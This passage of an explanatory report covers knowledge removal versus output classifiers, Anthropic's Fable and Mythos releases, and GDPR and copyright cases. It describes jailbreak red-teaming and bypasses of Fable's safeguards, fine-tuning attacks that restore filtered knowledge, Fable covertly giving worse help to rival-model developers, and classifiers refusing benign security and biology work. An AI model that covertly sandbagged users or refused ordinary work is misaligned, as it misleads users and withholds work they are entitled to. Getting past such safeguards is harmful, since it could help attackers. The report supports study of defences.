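| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The method in the second row comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Suppression was more than twice as resistant to fine-tuning as every other method at every model size, and at the largest size, undoing it took twenty times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the results are not exactly comparable across sizes. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject they were meant to keep.

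Suppression does not count as removal under the test that compares a treated model with one retrained without the material, because the suppressed model is harder to teach than a model that never saw medicine. That difference is useful to a developer worried about attackers, so imitating a retrained model is not always the best goal.

The protection was slight in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens were 0.01 percent of the largest model's training data, and every model Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually caught up with the unfiltered one.

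They also found that judging such methods without attacking them can mislead. Training programs keep running averages of recent adjustments to the weights. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the models became far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. With separate averages, suppression looked weaker before fine-tuning but lasted longer in the larger of the two models compared.

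### Comparing the measures of resistance

The token counts from these experiments look comparable, but each group measured something different.

| Experiment | Largest model attacked | Amount of fine-tuning | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens | Correct answers to biology questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | As much as needed | Tokens until the error on biology articles matched the unfiltered model's |
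| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion weights | About 0.5 million tokens | Lowest error reached, as a compute ratio |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights | As much as needed | Tokens until the error on PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's |

Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, and about 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The choice of text probably explains much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so the attacker had to make up for that training. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages. A little fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the style of medical papers, which lowers its error without teaching it much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that made each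 attack fastest.

On their medical exam questions, which are less sensitive to style, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack, but no longer worse than a model trained with medical tokens filtered out. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore informative, but nobody can use these figures to estimate how many tokens would protect a real model.

### Training with differential privacy

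Developers can also leave private text in the training data and limit what the model learns from any one passage. Differentially private training does this by computing how each passage would change the weights, scaling down any change above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model released in September 2025, this way. Its guarantee applies to passages of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. This means that, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, including a particular passage can make any outcome of training at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. When Google prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages, it found no sign that the model had memorized how they continued.

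Google reported that VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models of similar size from roughly five years earlier. The noise added during training lowers quality because it obscures useful patterns along with private details. The usual remedy is to train on much larger batches of text, which takes more computing power.

Repetition quickly weakens the guarantee. If Susan's phone number appears in ten passages, the limit rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which gives no protection. A developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge of biology therefore still has to filter the data or confine what the model learns from it.

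### How missing knowledge comes back

A user can give a model the knowledge it lacks by putting it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has never learned about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it has the concepts of size and stripes because it needs them to describe other things, such as zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. The developer could also remove the concept of stripes, but then the model would be worse at describing zebras.

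Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even a model whose dangerous knowledge has been perfectly removed needs a filter to catch people who try to reintroduce it. They argue this without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the same weakness. They wrote 1,000 biology questions that a layperson could answer only after reading the summary of a particular paper. With the summary in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, since it disrupts how a model processes dangerous text from any source. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

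How much this matters depends on how hard the text is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can look up a document gains little from a model that repeats it. A model that can search the web, read fifty papers and explain how they fit together would be much more helpful, even if it knew nothing about the subject beforehand. A provider that hosts the model can restrict what such searches return, but nobody can do that for a model running on someone else's computer.

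Models can also infer a fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a number. Without being shown any worked reasoning, a model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it. This was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. But a data filter that checks one document at a time would have let all of those distances through.

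Fine-tuning remains the main threat to open-weight models. Developers of some biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, have left the sequences of certain viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Other researchers later fine-tuned such models on viral data and restored part of the missing ability. They could do this because the sequences were in public databases, available to anyone able to train the model. Excluding material therefore protects best when the material is hard to obtain.

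### What kinds of knowledge exclusion suits

Excluding knowledge from training works best for precise facts that come from a small, recognizable part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with tendencies, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude, and that it may need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it. This is speculative, but it would explain why filtering out biology text worked and filtering out toxic text did not.

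Dual-use knowledge is specific, but it is hard to remove without losing valuable related knowledge. Facts about how viruses infect cells help people develop vaccines as well as weapons, and the two uses often draw on the same papers. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues' strictest filter discarded medicine and environmental science in order to remove biology. Removable modules reduce the damage from wrong labels, but Anthropic warns, as do Roland and colleagues, that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

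A developer also has to choose what to exclude before training begins. If a subject that seemed harmless turns out to be dangerous a year later, the developer can add it to an output filter, but excluding it from the training data would mean training a new model.

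## Safety classifiers on models that keep dangerous knowledge

Masking is most likely to substitute for removal on a model that the provider runs itself, because users can't switch off the safety classifier and the provider can repair it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results on such classifiers and relied on them in 2026 to release its most capable model to the public.

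### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic trains them. It starts from a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content to permit and to block. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. The training then goes as follows:

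1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. The developers add a large number of harmless requests, so that the classifier also learns what to let through.
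5. They fine-tune a language model on all of this to score how likely a text is to be harmful.

To cover a new subject, the developers rewrite the rules and repeat the process.

The first system had two classifiers. One read the request before the model began to answer. The other scored the answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. This second classifier had to judge unfinished text because users see an answer while the model is still writing it.

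### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, though the true figure could be from 3,200 to 7,400.

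An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained such answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model would give, no participant answered more than six, even with all their attempts combined. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifier, although a real attacker would still have received the text.

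They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In their simple model of such a project, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is

**0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006**

or about 0.6 percent. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration. An attacker who could fill a gap from a textbook would do better.

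The prototype classifier was unusable because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. However, the thousands of hours of red-teaming tested only the prototype.

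Anthropic then invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week in February 2025. Its announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got the model to answer at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four participants got it to answer all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

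This test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. The test is still a reason not to rely on a clean record, because anyone reporting on the fifth day would have concluded that the system had held.

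### Adding a probe inside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system. The old output classifier read only the answer, and attackers had obtained answers that looked harmless without the request. The new classifier reads the request and the answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that had worked against the old classifiers, it answered 49 and 32.3 percent correctly. So an attacker who gets past the filter may get noticeably worse answers. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

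Reading the whole exchange made the safeguards 50 percent more expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. At each token the probe calculates

**p = σ(w · a + b)**

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

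Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with the same harmless sentences as a good one, and a probe trained naively would learn to be suspicious of those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight in training proportional to

**e^(z_t)**

where z_t is the averaged score before its conversion into a probability. Harmless openings get low scores and therefore hardly count. A confident false alarm gets a high weight, so training corrects it strongly.

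In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 55 to 45 in the probe's favor. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The proofs that no filter outside a model can be perfect do not directly apply to a probe that reads the model's internal state.

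The table compares the four systems the researchers attacked. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
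| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in computing are large and well established, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testing of the last system produced one discovery in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. With so few events, a standard 95 percent interval extends to about 0.028. That interval includes the first system's rate of 0.019, so the last system's lower rate could be due to chance.

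Nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's failure to find one was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

### One model released under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic left that ability in the weights, and classifiers block its use in Fable but not in Mythos.

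If Anthropic had removed the knowledge, it could not have served both groups with a single set of weights. Removable modules, which Anthropic and others have tested on small models, might make that possible one day, but the company has not used them in a product. Classifiers allowed Anthropic to lift one restriction for one group of customers, and it planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity block but without the biology and chemistry block. This depends on vetting people well, and anyone who takes over a trusted customer's account gets the same access.

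Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on its answers. The system passes flagged requests to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A false alarm therefore usually results in a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer. In Anthropic's early data, this fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

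Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Tests by people who did try had mixed results, which SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* collects from the model's system card, the long technical report that accompanied the release:

- **A public reward program** produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular, simpler tasks.
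- **Trajectory Labs** spent five days getting Opus 4.8, protected by an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, to exploit a weakness in the Firefox browser.
- **The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body, got past the final safeguards for single requests about finding and exploiting weaknesses within a few hours. After about two days, it could also get the model to take several harmful actions in a row. It did not complete a long attack from start to finish.

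The institute warned against using these times to measure Fable's robustness, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. Still, a government team made more progress in days than the reward program's participants made in 1,000 hours. Etay Maor, a vice president at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that the protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades" because the capability remained in the model.

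### How a safety margin works

A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests the company knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous release.

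The margin makes some jailbreaks less dangerous. A person who gets slightly past the threshold may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, and would need a more powerful jailbreak to reach the requests Anthropic is worried about.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories behind this policy for cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
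| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorized break-in tests, finding weaknesses that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

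Text classifiers are limited in the second category because an exploit written for an authorized test can be identical to one written for an attack. The difference is who requested it and with whose permission, which no classifier can determine from the code, however accurate it is. Vetted access addresses this problem by checking the person making the request.

### The bypass and the export-control order

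On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

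The government's case is understandable even without a published argument. Anthropic had said that the model's abilities were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and only those safeguards separated Fable from Mythos. Within days, a bypass was known. Officials could not be sure that someone with the same method, or a better one, would stop at minor vulnerabilities. A bypass would have been much less alarming if the model had never learned these skills.

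Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the method had reached only the safety margin. The company also objected that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, nearly all new releases would stop, because every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses.

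The comparison with weaker models is the right test of the harm done by what Amazon's researchers obtained, since an attacker gains little from an answer available elsewhere. It is a weaker test of the method, because strong and weak models do equally well on the easiest tasks. Anthropic says the method did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but the public has only the company's account of what the report contained and how thoroughly anyone tried the method on harder targets.

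Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center agreed that both were extremely strong. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

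Because Anthropic ran the model itself, it could withdraw the model within hours and change its protection in under three weeks. But the fix targeted one known technique and made the classifier block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how serious the bypass was. The company has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below, using four scores:

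- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, once someone knows it.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level whatever its other scores.

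Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects it.

Under Anthropic's reading, the June bypass would rate very low on this scale. Oddly, one company's jailbreaks also become less severe on the scale when another company releases an equally capable model with weaker protection. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected such models within six to twelve months. The scale is a fair way to measure how much difference one provider's filter makes, but the public would not be any safer as the ratings fell.

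### What the safeguards cost

Security specialists immediately complained about Fable. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said that it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, found that a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic's head of product had conceded to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might at first block some benign requests.

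Biologists lost more, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked. It had no classifier precise enough to separate dangerous from ordinary work and did not want to hold the model back for everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains how the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

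Fable remained unusable for professional biology and drug development because it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Requests from that project would look much like requests from someone planning to poison people. Anthropic has since opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards.

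Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time an employee views the data and does not train models on it.

The blocks made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article published soon after the launch, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis could rank Fable only with the fallback active, so Opus 4.8 would have answered any test question that set off the classifiers. The ranking is a fair measure of what customers get, but safety researchers can't use it to judge the capabilities that the classifiers block.

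Some restrictions were invisible to users. drkpxl's blog post *Claude Fable 5* recounts that, according to the system card, Fable gave less effective help to people it detected developing rival language models, without telling them. After researchers protested, Anthropic replaced this measure with the visible fallback. Covert limits make some sense as security, since an attacker who doesn't know that a filter has acted can't easily learn to avoid it. But they also leave honest users, including evaluators, unable to tell whether a poor answer is the model's best.

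### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic sees all of Fable's traffic, so it can count fallbacks and measure computing costs accurately. It can also run the same attack on two systems and report which resists it better. SC Media describes one such comparison from the system card. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could go back whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on another computer.

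That 5.4 percent is the nearest thing to a published miss rate for Fable, but it describes one automated attacker. The figure of more than 99 percent for the repaired classifier describes one technique. The miss rate in actual use would be

**harmful requests passed ÷ (harmful requests passed + harmful requests blocked)**

and Anthropic's posts on the launch and the redeployment don't give one. The company would have to know how many harmful requests its classifiers had failed to notice. It could have experts read a random sample of the traffic it now stores, but if one request in a million is a successful attack, even a sample of a million would contain only about one. Attackers who are good enough to fool the classifier might fool the experts too.

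A provider also chooses which tests to run, how much time outsiders get and what counts as success. "No universal jailbreak" is a much easier standard to meet than "no harmful answer", and someone who keeps trying can eventually get a harmful answer even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) independently tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. He counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Across the two kinds of attack he ran on all three models, 5.76 percent succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against its successor, Fable 5.1.

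These percentages are weak evidence about the classifiers, because most of the categories, such as misinformation and psychological manipulation, are outside their scope. Exploit development is within their scope, and in that category attacks had success rates near zero against both Fable models but succeeded more often against Opus 4.8. This supports Anthropic's account. Fable 5.1's high overall figure may be partly due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against it.

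Franco also measured blocking separately from the success of attempts that got through. In the more persistent of the two attacks, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0 percent of attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1 percent. Among the attempts that got a reply, 10.1 percent drew a harmful one from Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent from Fable 5. Fable 5's advantage thus came mainly from declining to answer more often.

### From version 5.1 to the November pause

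Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again. Anthropic also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need, and improved the classifiers enough that they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. The new classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. As the models became more capable, the same classifier error became more dangerous, so Anthropic blocked more borderline requests.

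On November 9 Anthropic released version 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Three weeks later, on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It describes a six-week delay to a new model, which Amodei said the company could extend if its progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced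 AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the pause.

Anthropic had considered its classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2 at the beginning of the month, so the pause does not mean that it had given up on them. It does mean that a filter good enough for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one. Letting through one attack in a thousand may be acceptable when the model is only slightly better than what attackers already have, but not when it is much better. To protect the public, Anthropic is withholding its new models until the classifiers are good enough for them.

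## Whether the law accepts blocked outputs in place of deletion

Anthropic can decide for itself when its classifiers are good enough, but people whose phone numbers, novels or song lyrics are held in a model can ask a regulator or a court to decide. The outcome depends largely on whether the law forbids releasing the material or holding it, because a filter that prevents release still leaves the material in the model. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, for example, is itself a crime, and Bogen and colleagues list such images among the material a developer may have to remove. Courts and regulators disagree about personal data and copyrighted works.

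### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that an organization erase their personal data, for instance when it no longer needs the data or obtained them unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. If a company's training texts contain someone's phone number, the company can delete the number from them. It is unsettled whether the company must also do something about a model it has already trained on those texts.

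Bogen and colleagues stress that it is still under debate whether Article 17 also covers trained models, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does. They consider it extreme to erase a whole model because of one request, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people. A company could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but new ones would keep arriving.

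European law has accepted a form of masking before. In 2014, in a case about Google's Spanish search results, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man could have Google stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts when someone searched for his name. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website. People called this the right to be forgotten, although the information was only harder to find. The newspaper had published the notices lawfully, and the man objected to how easily a search for his name turned them up, whereas Susan may object to the company having her number at all.

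### Whether weights contain personal data

Susan can demand erasure from the weights only if they contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store any. A model breaks text into tokens and learns statistical relationships between them, and the authority reasoned that the tokens carry no information about a particular person. It concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. On this view, Susan may be entitled only to a filter that reliably blocks her number.

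The EDPB took a different position that December in its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told national authorities to assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
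- that anyone would obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident

An output filter helps with the second condition, but not with the first if an attacker could get hold of the weights. The EDPB therefore also wants authorities to consider how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model resists known attacks. A model that fails the test isn't automatically illegal, because the developer can argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the risk to the people concerned. The EDPB lists output filters among the safeguards that can support that argument.

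The Hamburg authority is right that no single weight contains Susan's number, but no single bit of a compressed file contains it either, and nobody doubts that the file holds the number if a program can recover it. In experiments, ChatGPT wrote out real people's contact details, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models store no personal data. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits that evidence better, because models memorize some people's details and not others'. It is also much harder to apply, since a regulator has to judge how thoroughly a developer has looked for leaks.

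### False statements and blocked names

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested how far masking a model's false statements about people can satisfy the GDPR, which treats them as inaccurate personal data. Its first complaint against OpenAI, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it when a prompt contained his name would also block all other information about him.

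The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped calling him a murderer. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and argued that a company can't comply with the law merely by hiding such information from users.

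That argument is weaker for invented facts than for memorized ones. The training data presumably contained no document accusing Holmen of the crimes, so there was nothing to delete. Retraining without his name might even lead to more false claims, since a model with less information about someone may invent more. For Holmen, a reliable filter or an accurate web search may be a better remedy than removal.

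The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart, which received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025.

Such a filter could be crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". It did the same with several other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood was convicted in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower, and had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name.

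The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claims about Hood, but also from saying that he had exposed the bribery. It also affected everyone else called Brian Hood. And because a blocked name was easy to notice, the public could infer who had probably complained, much as a filter around Susan's number could help someone confirm it.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright gives authors control over copying as well as publication, so storing a work in a model may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the work. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" among them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word when given simple prompts.

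On November 11, 2025, the court ruled for GEMA. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), it held that the lyrics memorized in the model were a reproduction and that the answers to users were another. German law counts any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it makes the work perceptible to human senses, even indirectly. A vinyl record qualifies even though people need a player to hear the music. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the judges relied mainly on the outputs, which they thought could not be coincidence, and much less on technical details of the model.

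OpenAI had invoked the EU's text and data mining exception, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them by computer. The court held that permanent memorization goes beyond analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and disclose information, and left the amount of damages to be decided later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports.

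If OpenAI had blocked the lyrics perfectly, it would have avoided the court's finding about the outputs but, by the court's reasoning, not its finding about the weights. In practice it might have avoided both, because GEMA relied on the outputs to show what the weights contained. MME (2026) describes the models' ability to reproduce the lyrics on request as the decisive factor in the case. A filter can therefore protect a developer in court by hiding the evidence, unless the claimant finds a way around it, for example by fine-tuning the model, which is how Liu and colleagues recovered long passages from novels.

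Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the court for drawing broad conclusions about AI training from a few selected examples. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court treated statistical patterns as copies although the model contains no physical copy. The first criticism has some force, since nine famous songs are weak evidence of how much of its training data a model memorizes. But the evidence for those nine songs was strong, and under the second criticism many compressed files would not count as copies either.

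The same Munich court used that comparison in 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges likened the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which discard some detail but still count as copies. They found four separate infringements, of which a filter would have addressed only the last: copying the songs for training, memorizing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs.

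The OpenAI ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case in July 2026 as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### Stable Diffusion's weights in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that Getty Images, a picture agency, had brought against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Little of the case was left by then. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty abandoned its claims about both training and outputs, and Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which settled the dispute over outputs because it gave Getty what it could have won on that claim.

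Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it was or contained a copy of a work (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). She found, on the evidence, that the weights had never contained or stored such a copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty had argued that this didn't matter, because it was enough that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in the UK (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

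The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Both asked whether the weights held a copy. GEMA showed the judges near-identical lyrics, but Getty, as Mondaq points out, presented no similar evidence. If a claimant proved that a model had memorized an entire novel, a London judge could follow the Getty ruling and still find an infringing copy.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was due to take its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

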